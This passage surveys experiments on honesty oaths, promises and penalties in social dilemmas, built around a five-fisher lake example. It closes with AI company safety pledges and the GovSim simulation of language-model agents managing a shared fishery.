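Ten of the 21 oaths raised compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. (These figures come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the gaps in the table.) The best one named the exact act it covered and cut the tax lost from 21.9% to 11.6%. Most of the other successful oaths ruled out a convenient misunderstanding by stating that misreporting was forbidden, defining what counted as dishonest, or saying who would lose by it.

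Appeals to character, honour, empathy and trust had little effect. This counts somewhat against the self-image account, although a pledge might affect how people see themselves without mentioning self-image. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that such appeals have little effect in an anonymous setting because there is nobody to impress. Aarhus University's *A promise is not just a promise*, a summary of the research for the public, adds that trust may matter more where people have closer bonds. That is plausible for five neighbours on a lake, but the experiment did not test it.

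The results are stronger evidence for using an oath than for any particular wording. The plain oath's gain was not significant, but none of the other 20 oaths did significantly better than it after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They also did not test the added sentences without a promise, so "Misreporting is forbidden" might work just as well on a notice, particularly since Gächter and colleagues found that most people obey even an arbitrary rule.

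Testing pledge wordings is more reliable than asking experts which will work. Before seeing the results, members of the team that had chosen the oaths predicted how well each would do, but their predictions correlated only 0.07 with the outcome. Members of the public predicted the order at least as well. A group will learn more by trying two wordings for a month each than by debating them.

### Before the act, and the failure of signing first

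In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign an honesty declaration at the top instead of the bottom. Signing first was supposed to make people think about ethics before they had a chance to cheat. Governments tried it because moving a signature box costs almost nothing.

All five authors later joined two other researchers to check the result. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) describe six new studies with 5,794 participants. One repeated the first of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235 people instead of 101. None of the six found that signing first made people more honest.

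They also re-examined the original field experiment, in which 13,488 customers of a car insurer had reported their mileage. Before the experiment began, the cars in one group had travelled an average of about 15,000 miles further than those in the other. Chance would almost never produce such a gap between groups of that size, so something had gone wrong with the random assignment. The journal withdrew the paper in *Retraction for Shu et al* (2021). According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*, it did so because of concern that somebody had fabricated data, and the retraction notice cited evidence from the blog Data Colada.

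This failure concerns the position of a signature, and Kristal and colleagues make no claim about signing compared with not signing. *Collective Honesty?* reports one small experiment that does make that comparison. In it, 2 of 20 people who signed at the top of a form exaggerated their results, compared with 9 of 23 who signed nothing. The sample is too small to give a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

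In the oath experiment, all participants who took an oath did so before they reported their income. Those who took it immediately before reporting paid 87.4% of their tax, and those who took it earlier, before the sorting task, paid 85.0%. The difference is small, but the fishers can easily make use of it by repeating the pledge on the first morning of each month, before the boats leave.

### Specific promises and visible reminders

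In a study published in 2013, Katie Baca-Motes and four colleagues tested pledges on 2,416 guests at a California hotel. At check-in, some guests promised in general terms to be environmentally friendly during their stay, and others promised specifically to reuse their towels. Some also received a lapel pin as a symbol of the promise. The guests didn't know they were in an experiment or that anyone would record their towel use.

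Guests who made the specific promise and received a pin were over 25% more likely than the control group to hang up at least one towel for reuse, and they hung up over 40% more towels in total. The first figure is relative, so if 60 in 100 guests in the control group hung up a towel, more than 75 in 100 of those with the promise and pin did.

Both figures measure the combined effect of the promise and the pin, so a hotel that copies only the promise can't assume it will get the same results. The pin could have helped by reminding guests of their promise, by showing it to other people, or by being a small gift that guests felt they should repay. To measure the effect of the promise alone, one has to compare guests who only promised with guests who neither promised nor got a pin. Comparing guests who promised and wore a pin with guests who only promised shows what the pin adds. Giving other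 guests a pin without asking for a promise would test whether a gift or a reminder is enough.

On the lake, the simplest equivalent of a pin is a board by the dock with the limit written across the top. Everyone sees the board when they have fish in their hands, whereas a pin is out of sight if its owner has left their jacket in the boat.

### Whether to start with a small request

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the experiments that introduced the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request comes before a large one. They asked householders in California to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Fewer than 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed. Of those who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a three-inch sign about safe driving, 76% agreed. Nearly half of those who had only signed a petition about keeping California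 beautiful also agreed, although a different person made the second request. Freedman and Fraser suggested that after doing a small favour, people come to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things.

Later researchers have rarely found such a large effect. Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled the experiments in 1983 and found a weak effect overall, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or the opposite one. Freedman and Fraser measured only whether people agreed to the sign, so the technique may help to collect pledges without getting people to keep them.

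A group can still have a good reason to start small. If the fishers first agree only to weigh their catches in public for a month, they find out how much each of them takes and whether the fish stock recovers as expected. They then know what they are promising when they pledge to keep to a limit.

### Commitment to a rule and commitment to each other

A pledge made in front of friends can commit a person to both the rule and the friends. *Committed Dishonesty*, by Zickfeld, Karg and colleagues, pooled 226 results from experiments with 40,972 people and found that these two kinds of commitment have opposite effects on honesty. Oaths and pledges to follow a norm made people more honest by about 0.27 standard deviations. Commitment to another person or a group, for instance by sharing the proceeds of a task, made them less honest by 0.22. A later revision reduced these estimates to 0.24 and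 0.17. Both are probably still too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

Five researchers, three of them from that project, then ran seven preregistered experiments with 7,566 people (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*). They confirmed that an oath helps slightly, reducing the odds of claiming a higher result by about a fifth. Commitment to a partner had no clear effect. When people had both an oath and a partner, most of the oath's benefit disappeared.

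In the last experiment, participants rolled dice in private and earned money only when they reported a double, which honest players would do about 17% of the time. People playing alone reported doubles in 32% of rounds without an oath and 27% with one. For pairs who shared the winnings, the figures were 37% and 36%.

The experiment in *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* supports the same conclusion. When future managers were offered a truth-telling oath, the share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41%, although the evidence for this overall drop is weak. The oath was much more effective against lies that cost the other player money than against lies that benefited both players.

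Two fishers who land their catches together are in the same position as the dice players, because each can sign that the other landed 10 tons when both landed 12. The pledge should therefore cover both keeping to the limit and weighing honestly, and someone outside the partnership should read the scale.

### Willing volunteers and pledges that replace action

Better behaviour among people who pledged than among those who didn't is very weak evidence that a pledge works, though groups that use pledges often cite it. Suppose that 60 of 100 fishers on a larger lake would keep the limit anyway. Fifty of them pledge, as do 10 of the other 40, and the pledge changes nobody's behaviour. Then 83% of those who pledged keep the limit, compared with 25% of those who didn't, and the gap of 58 points comes entirely from who chose to pledge.

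To separate a pledge's effect from differences between people who sign and people who refuse, researchers can offer it to people picked at random and compare everyone who got the offer, including those who declined, with everyone who didn't. In *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, online workers tossed a coin ten times and reported the number of heads. All but two of those offered an oath signed it, so willingness to sign can't explain the results. Workers offered the oath claimed 6.06 heads on average and the others 6.33, when honest reports would average 5. The share who claimed ten heads, which an honest player gets about once in a thousand attempts, was 12.9% among workers offered the oath and 17.8% among the others.

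When the researchers excluded everyone who claimed ten heads, they could no longer detect any effect of the oath. The oath seems to have discouraged only the biggest lies. If fishers behave similarly, a pledge may prevent a 20-ton catch but not a habit of landing half a ton too much.

Some people also treat making a pledge as a substitute for acting on it. Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues reported in 2009 that students who had an experimenter acknowledge a plan that mattered to their identity, such as studying hard to become a good lawyer, later did less to carry it out than students whose plan went unnoticed. Kirk Kristofferson and colleagues published an experiment closer to the hotel pin in 2014. They gave passers-by a free poppy to support war veterans and soon afterwards asked them for a donation. People who had received the poppy in an envelope gave more than people who had worn it in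 public view.

The danger is greatest when people are praised just for making a pledge and nobody asks about it again. A group can wait to thank its members until the end of the month, when the board shows who landed 10 tons.

### A pledge for the lake

The five fishers could each copy out the following text, read it aloud to the other four and sign it:

> I, Maria, will land no more than my fifth of whatever the lake holds above 50 tons. In May, when the lake is full, that is 10 tons. Before I take any fish home, I will weigh them on the dock scale and write the weight on the board. Landing more than my fifth or leaving fish off the board breaks this pledge, even if I do it to help one of the others. Each ton I take beyond the limit means two tons fewer in the lake next month. This pledge starts when all five of us have signed, and binds me as long as at least three of the other four keep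 theirs. We will review the limit on 31 October.

Each clause has a reason:

- "I, Maria". Students in a dormitory study by Theodore Wang and Richard Katzev went on recycling after the programme ended if they had signed for themselves, but not if they had signed as a group. A member who signs as "we" can also wait for the others to act.
- "My fifth", with the figure for May. The most effective oath named the exact act that it covered. The formula lowers the catch when the stock falls, and the number saves anyone from having to work it out at the dock.
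- The scale and the board. They remind each fisher of the pledge just before the moment of temptation, and give the others something to check.
- What breaks the pledge. Oaths that stated what was forbidden, or what counted as dishonest, did well. A fisher who knows that unrecorded fish count can't call them an oversight.
- "Even if I do it to help one of the others". Loyalty to a partner can cancel the benefit of an oath, so the pledge names that temptation openly.
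- The two tons. The oath that described the loss to the Red Cross was among the best, and this sentence does the same for the lake. It also repeats the reason for the limit to anyone who has forgotten the discussion.
- All five signatures. Nobody has to go first, and each fisher learns that the others have decided the same way. The price is that one refusal stops everything, so the group should find out privately beforehand whether anyone objects, and why. If one person will not sign on any terms, the other four can change the number and start without them.
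- Three of the other four. One cheat doesn't release everybody, but nobody has to go on sparing fish for two or more cheats to catch.
- The review date. People sign more freely when they know that the promise will end. It also gives the group a chance to correct the limit if 10 tons turns out to be too much for the lake.

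## Why pledges to a group are kept and when they need penalties

Even after all five fishers have signed, nothing forces them to keep to the limit. Maria still gains a net 0.6 tons for each extra ton she lands, because the other four bear most of the loss. If the fishers cared only about fish, their pledges would not change how much they caught, and the lake would empty as fast as before.

People in experiments behave better than this. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) analysed 35 years of published experiments on prisoner's dilemmas and found that communication was the strongest and most reliable predictor of cooperation. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the typical member of a group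 that talks cooperates more than about 84% of people in groups that don't. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups.

In an experiment that Robyn Dawes, Jeanne McTavish and Harriet Shaklee published in 1977, discussing the dilemma raised cooperation from about 30% to about 70%, while chatting about something else made little difference. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) lists three ways talk might raise cooperation: it may make people feel closer, help them judge who is likely to cooperate, or let them make promises that they then don't want to break. A group that wants its pledges kept needs to know which of these explains the effect.

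### Loyalty to the group or a promise to it

In 1988 John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and Robyn Dawes published experiments that compared group loyalty with promises. They divided people into two groups of seven, and each person could keep some money or give it up to benefit others. While they were thinking it over, some people believed that their own group would benefit, and some believed that the other group would. Just before they decided, some learned that the opposite was true. *The Threshold-of-the-Room Effect* lists cooperation rates for an experiment with this design.

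| Group people thought would benefit | Group that would benefit | Cooperation without discussion | Cooperation after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 37% | 79% |
| Own | Other | 30% | 59% |
| Other | Own | 45% | 32% |
| Other | Other | 20% | 30% |

Discussion more than doubled cooperation when people thought their own group would benefit. It had little effect when they thought the other group would, so discussion evidently doesn't make people generous to everyone.

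Loyalty has a harder time explaining the two middle rows. People who had talked about helping their own group often still gave up the money when only the other group could gain from it, though loyal members should have kept it. People who had believed during the discussion that the other group would benefit gave no more than usual when they learned that their own group would, though loyal members should have given more. The pattern makes more sense if people were doing what they had just agreed to do.

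In another experiment, Orbell and his colleagues found that cooperation was substantially higher in groups where every member had promised to cooperate. In the other groups, people who had promised were no more likely to cooperate than people who hadn't, and the number of others who had promised made no difference. The researchers did not decide which groups would be unanimous, so the unanimous groups may simply have contained more cooperative people. Even so, the result favours a pledge that takes effect only when everybody has signed, as the fishers' does.

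In 1994, Norbert Kerr and Cynthia Kaufman-Gilliland ran a sharper test of whether talk raises cooperation by making people care more about the group or by getting them to make promises. If talk works by making people care more, it should help most when a contribution does the group a lot of good, and hardly at all when the contribution is useless. A promise binds the person who made it in either case, so talk that works through promises should help about equally in both. They varied the chance that a person's contribution would matter, and let some groups talk beforehand. Talk raised cooperation by about the same amount however much the contribution mattered, as the promise explanation predicts.

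A pledge is useful on a lake, where one fisher can often argue that a few extra tons won't make any difference this month. Concern for the group alone might not restrain a fisher who believes this, but having promised to take 10 tons is a reason to take only 10 even if the argument is true.

Loyalty may still help a little. According to *Encouraging cooperation*, sorting people into groups creates some solidarity, but this has a relatively weak effect on cooperation. People did cooperate more after talking through an unrelated task that had real consequences and required them to coordinate. The fishers might therefore repair the dock together before they discuss catches, but this would not replace a promise.

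### Guilt at letting people down

People might keep a promise because they would feel guilty about disappointing whoever relied on it. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, call this guilt aversion and test it with a two-player game. The first player can stay out, which gives each player $5, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can either take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gives the first player $12 unless it lands on 1. A first player who gets nothing never learns whether the second player took the $14 or rolled a 1.

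Let τ (tau) be how likely the second player thinks the first player considers the fair choice. The first player then expects 10τ dollars on average, because the die roll is worth $10, and this is also how much the selfish choice would disappoint them. If γ (gamma) is the second player's sensitivity to guilt, the selfish choice is worth 14 − 10γτ. The second player acts fairly if

14 − 10γτ < 10, which means γτ > 0.4.

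A second player with a γ of 0.6 acts selfishly if they think the first player gives them a 50% chance of being fair, because 0.6 × 0.5 is only 0.3. If they think the first player puts the chance at 90%, the product is 0.54 and they act fairly. A promise can change the second player's choice by raising the first player's expectations, provided the second player knows it has done so.

*Promises & Partnership*, a working paper by Charness and Dufwenberg (2004), reports on an experiment in which one player could send a handwritten note before the game. In some sessions, staying out paid each player $7 instead of $5, which made trust less attractive.

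| Value of staying out | Who could send a note | Second players who chose fairly | Pairs that cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Nobody | 44% | 20% |
| $5 | Second player | 67% | 50% |
| $5 | First player | 39% | 26% |
| $7 | Nobody | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | Second player | 49% | 31% |

Notes helped when they came from the person who would later face the temptation, but notes from the first player, who could only ask for fairness, had no significant effect. So on the lake, it is not enough for one fisher to urge the others to hold back; each of them has to say what they will do.

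Of the 48 second players whose notes contained a promise, 79% chose fairly, compared with 33% of the 43 who could have made one and didn't. Part of that gap may exist because people who choose to promise are already more inclined to be fair, as may also be true of the households and fishers who volunteer for a pledge. Second players who chose fairly also thought that first players expected more of them, as the theory predicts. But their plans might have caused their beliefs, since someone who intends to be fair may assume that others can tell.

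Fear of what the experimenters would think doesn't seem to explain the result. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a double-blind repetition of the experiment, designed to rule out the influence of an outside observer. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

The form of the promise did matter. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let players send a ready-made promise or nothing at all. Players cooperated about as much as when they could send no messages. A ready-made promise may do little to raise the recipient's expectations because it takes no thought to send and reads the same from everyone. The fishers can copy out an agreed text for precision, but each should also tell the others in their own words what they intend to do.

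### Keeping one's word to a particular person

Guilt aversion implies that a promise works only through the expectation it creates in the other person, so a promise made by somebody else should work equally well if it creates the same expectation. Vanberg (2008) tested this in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* by giving people new partners after they had made their promises.

In his experiment, 192 students in Jena exchanged short messages in pairs before they knew which of them would decide. The choice was the same as in the earlier game, but in euros and without the option of staying out. Most people promised to act fairly. The computer then gave half of the deciders a new partner and told them so. These deciders could read the messages their new partner had exchanged with someone else. The partners did not know whether a switch had happened, so those who had received a promise expected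 much the same either way.

Deciders who had made a promise and stayed with the same partner acted fairly 73% of the time. When they were moved to a partner who had received the same promise from someone else, they acted fairly only 54% of the time, although they thought this partner expected almost as much of them. The rate was 52% when the new partner had received no promise, so other people's promises raised expectations without changing behaviour.

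After the switch, deciders whose new partner had received a promise from someone else chose fairly 54% of the time, whether or not they had made a promise themselves. This also answers the objection that people who promise are simply nicer, because nicer people should have stayed nicer to their new partners.

Vanberg concludes that people want to keep their word for its own sake, and that they feel bound to the person they gave it to. A pledge to four named people may therefore not protect a fifth. If one of the fishers sells their boat, the buyer and the remaining fishers haven't promised each other anything, so the group should repeat the pledge whenever its membership changes. One fisher also can't usefully promise on behalf of the rest.

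### Expectations that one's own promise created

Vanberg could vary expectations only by using promises from third parties. In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) varied them while keeping the person who made the promise paired with the person who received it.

After making the promise, the promisor was randomly given a reliable or an unreliable device. The reliable device gave a five in six chance of being able to make the promised payment, and the unreliable one gave a one in six chance. Both players learned which device it was, but only the promisor then learned whether payment was possible.

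When a promisor can pay the full $12, the promise and the cost of keeping it are the same with either device, but the partner's expectations differ. A partner who trusts the promise completely expects 5/6 × $12 = $10 with the reliable device. With the unreliable one, the same partner expects only $2 and would hardly be disappointed to receive nothing. Promisors paid more with the reliable device, which suggests that expectations matter.

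The effect came mainly from people who had made a promise. Ederer and Stremitzer therefore propose conditional guilt aversion, in which people mind disappointing an expectation only if their own promise supports it. This also fits Vanberg's result, because the deciders he moved to new partners had not created those partners' expectations. Ederer and Stremitzer's experiment didn't switch partners as Vanberg's did, so it leaves open whether a promise also has some force that doesn't depend on expectations. Slightly less than half of the participants showed no sign of guilt aversion, and its strength varied widely among the rest.

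Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that people who receive promises should make their expectations plain. When Maria pledges 10 tons, the others can answer that they are leaving fish in the lake because they count on her to do the same. They should avoid remarks such as "We all know how these things go." If Maria believes that nobody expects her to keep the limit, she has less reason to feel guilty about exceeding it.

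### Covenants with and without a sword

In all these experiments, a substantial minority broke their promises, and on the lake one cheat can set off a decline. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought promises needed force behind them, writing that covenants without the sword "are but words". In 1992 Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested his claim in the laboratory with a common-pool resource.

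Groups of eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one whose returns fell as more people used it. Some groups could talk once, others before every decision. In some groups, members could pay a small fee to impose a larger fine on another member. The researchers compared what each group earned from the shared investment with the most it could have earned. The table gives results for the version where members had 25 tokens each and so could do the most damage.

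| Condition | Yield before fees and fines (% of maximum) | Yield after fees and fines (% of maximum) | Decisions that broke an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21 | 21 | – |
| One discussion | 55 | 55 | 25% |
| Repeated discussion | 73 | 73 | 13% |
| Fines without talk | 37 | 9 | – |
| One discussion, fines imposed by the researchers' rules | 85 | 67 | 1% |
| One discussion, group chose to have fines | 93 | 90 | 4% |
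| One discussion, group chose not to have fines | 56 | 56 | 42% |

A single conversation more than doubled the group's yield, so Hobbes was wrong that promises are useless without force behind them. Fines without conversation worked badly. Members who couldn't talk, and so couldn't agree on how much was too much to take, spent so heavily on fining one another that they ended up with less than groups that had no fines.

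Groups did best when they had talked and then decided to allow fines. These groups rarely used the fines, and lost only 3 points of their yield to fees and penalties. But each figure comes from a handful of groups, and those that chose fines may have been more determined to cooperate from the start, so the results don't establish that choosing a penalty makes people accept it.

Larger collections of evidence also support combining the two methods. *Institutions and Cooperation*, by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, examined rules that groups can use to change a social dilemma. Of the features it covered, sanctions (rewards as well as punishments) and communication increased cooperation the most. *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 187 results, estimates the effect of rewards at 0.51 standard deviations and that of punishments at 0.70, a difference that could be due to chance.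 Both worked better when they cost something to administer, perhaps because a member who pays to punish someone shows that they care about the rule.

### How large a penalty has to be

A fisher who takes an extra ton gains 0.6 tons overall. If the others detect it with probability p and the fine is F tons, a fisher who cares only about fish will comply when p × F is greater than 0.6. The fine must therefore exceed 0.6 tons if the group catches every cheat, 1.2 tons if it catches half of them, and 3 tons if it catches one in five.

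A pledge lowers the fine needed. Suppose that breaking her word troubles Maria as much as losing c tons of fish. She then complies when c + p × F is greater than 0.6. If c is 0.7, she needs no fine at all. If c is 0.4 and the scale detects every violation, any fine above 0.2 tons is enough. A better scale or a pledge that people take seriously can therefore replace a harsher fine.

The natural penalty on the lake is for the offender to take two tons less the following month for every ton over the limit, which is the amount the lake has lost. If Maria lands 11 tons from a full lake, 49 remain and grow to 98. She then takes 8 and the others take 10 each, which leaves 50, and the lake is full again a month later. Nobody else has lost anything. Maria gets 19 tons over the two months instead of 20, but she would have had 20.6 if nobody had noticed. Even a purely selfish fisher will keep to the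 limit if the chance of detection is above three in eight.

### Commitments among players who only copy success

Some researchers use evolutionary models to study commitment among players with no conscience. The simulated players follow fixed strategies, and strategies that earn more spread because others copy them. In an influential version that The Anh Han and colleagues published in 2013, some players give up a small part of their payoff before a prisoner's dilemma to propose an agreement to cooperate. Anyone who accepts and then defects owes compensation. Without adequate compensation, players who accept every agreement and then break it come to dominate the population. Agreements sustain cooperation when compensation is high enough and proposing them requires giving up little.

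Suppose a player gets 1 point for mutual cooperation and 2 for defecting against a cooperator. If a player who breaks an agreement to cooperate owes compensation, breaking it yields 2 points minus the compensation, which is worse than keeping it when the compensation exceeds 1 point.

Real partners can often also walk away. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) adds this option. If either player leaves, the interaction ends and both get a guaranteed payoff that is higher than for mutual defection but lower than for mutual cooperation. In the simulations, more players accepted a commitment when they could leave afterwards, but they then left instead of cooperating. Even a tiny cost of maintaining the commitment reduced cooperation almost to zero.

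Rewards for keeping the commitment restored cooperation once they reached about 0.75 points. That is less than the 1 point a player gains by defecting, probably because defectors also lose ground to players who stay out, who in turn lose ground to players who cooperate under a commitment. Cooperation spread when only committed players who cooperated got the reward. When all committed players who didn't defect qualified, some learned to sign, leave and collect the reward. The looser rule could still produce higher total payoffs where leaving was worth a lot and there was little money for rewards.

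A group that organises a shared task can easily make the mistake of rewarding people who haven't broken their pledge, even if they never had to act on it. If an office gives a free lunch to everyone who signed the kitchen rota and didn't miss a turn, people will sign up and then arrange to be away in their week, so the lunch should go to those who cleaned.

These models leave out everything that Vanberg and the others measured, so they probably overstate the penalties that human groups need. The models are a better guide to large, anonymous groups, or to organisations that have replaced the people who made a promise.

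### Who chooses to be bound

Members have to agree to a system of pledges or fines before it can help them. Lokhorst, van Dijk and Staats (2009) found in *Public Commitment Making as a Structural Solution in Social Dilemmas* that both trusting and distrustful people who chose public pledges seemed to want them for the group's benefit. So a fisher who asks for written pledges is not necessarily accusing anyone, and might tell the others that.

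People may also need experience of a system before they like it. In a study published in 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let players in a public goods game choose every round between a group with punishments and rewards and one without. Only about a third chose the group with punishments and rewards at the start, but nearly everyone had joined it by the end, after seeing that its members earned more. The five fishers could try the two-for-one penalty for three months and then vote again.

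### Penalties that make people less willing

A fine can also reduce the discomfort of breaking a promise, which the calculation so far has left out. Suppose Maria's c is 0.7, more than the 0.6 tons she would gain by overfishing, so she keeps her word without a fine. The group then introduces a fine that costs her 0.3 tons on average, and she begins to think of extra fish as something she can buy. If c falls to 0.1, c and the fine add up to only 0.4, and she starts to overfish.

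The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed at the higher level after the centres dropped the fine. In their 2000 paper, Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had come to see the teachers' extra time as a service with a price. They also consider an explanation that relies less on morals, in which parents learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them.

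Threatening people with a penalty can cause resentment. In a 2003 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, an investor sent money to a partner, the experimenters tripled it, and the investor asked for some of it back. Partners returned about 41% of the tripled sum when no fine was possible, about 30% when the investor threatened to fine them for returning too little, and about 48% when the investor could have threatened a fine but chose not to. Choosing not to threaten a fine seems to have earned the investor some goodwill.

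In a 1999 study by Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick, participants played factory managers who had agreed to limit pollution. A weak system of inspections and fines made them less likely to comply than no system at all. Participants who faced fines tended to treat the decision as a business matter, while those who didn't were more likely to see it as an ethical one. A group that can't check catches properly may therefore do better to rely on the pledge alone than to add a fine it can rarely impose.

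Groups can still use penalties. Ostrom studied communities that had managed meadows, forests and irrigation water for centuries, and reported in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that they typically started with mild sanctions and raised them for serious or repeated offences. The people who monitored compliance were members or answered to the members. A small first penalty shows an offender that somebody noticed, and reassures conditional cooperators that they aren't being exploited.

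The fishers might respond to a first overrun with a conversation and the two-for-one repayment. For a second within a year, they could ask for three tons for each excess ton, and for a third they could suspend the offender for a month. They should describe the repayment as putting back what the lake has lost, because a fisher who repays the fish hasn't bought anything, unlike a parent who pays for a teacher's time.

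### Pledges among states

Governments face the same choice, but no authority above them can collect a fine. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries accepted binding limits on their greenhouse gas emissions. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the difference in the next period, plus another 30% of it as a penalty. But any country could avoid the penalty by leaving, as players did in Song and Han's simulations. Canada, which was far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011, before the penalty could apply.

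Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target, reports on its progress and submits to review by the others, with no penalty for missing the target. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this pledge-and-review approach in the laboratory in 2016. Players proposed a target for their group, pledged individual contributions and then decided what to pay towards avoiding a shared loss. In some groups, the players also reviewed one another. The review affected the targets and pledges more than it affected the contributions.

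The subjects were students with a few euros at stake, so the result may not hold for governments, which must answer to voters and deal with one another for decades. Still, it fits the earlier evidence that an audience improves what people say more reliably than what they do. A review that compares pledges will reward ambitious pledges. The fishers' board records actual catches, so promises alone are less likely to make a fisher look good.

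Barrett and Dannenberg had already found in 2012 that most groups avoided a catastrophe when players knew exactly how much they had to contribute. Each player could see that the group would fail if they held back. When the threshold could lie anywhere within a wide range, cooperation collapsed. A group facing a threshold may therefore gain more from finding out how much the lake can bear than from a stricter penalty.

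Some treaties have given countries a reason to stay. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in them with countries outside the agreement. As more countries joined, staying out became more expensive. Barrett has long argued that treaties should work this way, because it makes participation worthwhile instead of relying on states to punish one another.

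### Pledges by AI companies

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about the safety of their AI systems. More joined later, for a total of 16. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights, the files of numbers needed to run a copy of the model. The government set no penalty for breaking these commitments.

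In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score what the 16 companies had disclosed about each commitment. The average company got only slightly more than half of the points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

A high score doesn't show that the pledge had any effect, since nobody knows what the company would have done without it. A company with a low score may still have kept its word, because it may have good security that it prefers not to describe. But other signatories can't see that security, and a promise they can't check gives them little more assurance than no promise. The commitments should therefore have specified what each company would publish and when.

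Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, had also made a stronger promise on its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. By October 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger point without comparable ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. A fisher could use the same argument to justify overfishing a lake that others are already emptying.

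In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reason is the same as in the lake example. A company that pauses alone loses customers and researchers while the others carry on, and its pause may not make anyone safer.

The original pledge had a large audience but lacked most of what gets people to keep a pledge to a group. Anthropic's competitors had not made the same promise in return, no outsider could impose a penalty, and the company could change the text itself. The fishers' pledge also depends on what others do, since it lapses if fewer than three of the other four keep theirs. But the fishers wrote that condition into the pledge before anyone was tempted to break it, and the board by the dock shows everybody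 whether the condition has been met. A company that makes a pause conditional on its lead would have to state in advance how the lead is measured and let someone else measure it. Otherwise, whenever a pause would be expensive, the company can decide that its competitors are too close for it to pause.

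## Universal rules in groups of artificial agents

Researchers can run a group of language-model agents through the same simulated year of fishing twice, changing only one sentence, and read every message the agents send. They could not repeat a year this way with human fishers. Researchers can also write programs that follow a universal rule by design. Both methods test whether universalization changes what a group does, although results about programs may not carry over to people.

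### How GovSim works

In GovSim, the simulation that supplied the numbers for the lake, five agents with names such as John and Kate all run on the same language model. They know how fast the fish reproduce, earn $1,000 per ton, and have the goal of making as much money as they can over many months. Each month goes as follows:

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to request. If the requests exceed the stock, the program hands out the fish one ton at a time, at random, to agents that still want more.
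2. A simulated mayor announces every agent's catch, and the agents discuss it in a group chat.
3. Each agent notes what it needs to remember for its planning.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses.

A run lasts at most twelve months. Piatti and colleagues measure how long the stock survives, how much each agent catches, how equal the catches are, and how often an agent takes more than the sustainable amount. They also measure efficiency, the group's catch as a percentage of the most the lake could have yielded. Two other scenarios use the same numbers but replace the lake with a pasture that shepherds share or a river that factories pollute.

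The tests covered models from 2023 and the first half of 2024, with five runs of each model in each scenario. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in 8 of its 15 runs, and most of the smaller models used it up in the first month. GPT-4-turbo survived all five fishery runs but none of the pasture runs, although the arithmetic is the same in both. GPT-4o's agents never ran out of fish, but they fished so cautiously that each caught only about 71 tons in a year instead of 120.

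Removing the group chat for four of the better models raised the share of catches above the sustainable amount by more than 20 percentage points. Survival time fell by only about a month, which could be due to chance.

Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the survival rates are out of date. The effect of changing the agents' instructions is of more lasting interest.

### One sentence about everyone

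To test universalization, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory. In the lake scenario, the sentence was "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month", where F was calculated from the current stock. On average, survival rose by 4 months, each agent's total gain by 29 units and efficiency by 24 percentage points. These averages exclude Claude 3 Opus, which was too expensive to test again, and two cases in which a model already survived the full year.

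The effect varied widely. Survival didn't change in 8 of the 40 remaining combinations of model and scenario. It rose by an average of about six months in the fishery, four in the pasture and three in the pollution scenario. GPT-4o now survived all 15 runs, and its agents in the fishery raised their yearly catch from 71 tons to 117. A stated limit evidently helps groups that take too little as well as those that take too much, because it shows members how much they can safely take.

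The test's weakness is that the sentence gives agents the sustainable amount, F, which they can treat as a recommended catch without considering what would happen if everyone did the same. Dal Bó and Dal Bó's moral messages also named a contribution, but they compared these messages with one that named the same contribution without a moral reason. GovSim has no such comparison, so its result doesn't separate the effect of moral reasoning from the effect of giving agents the number.

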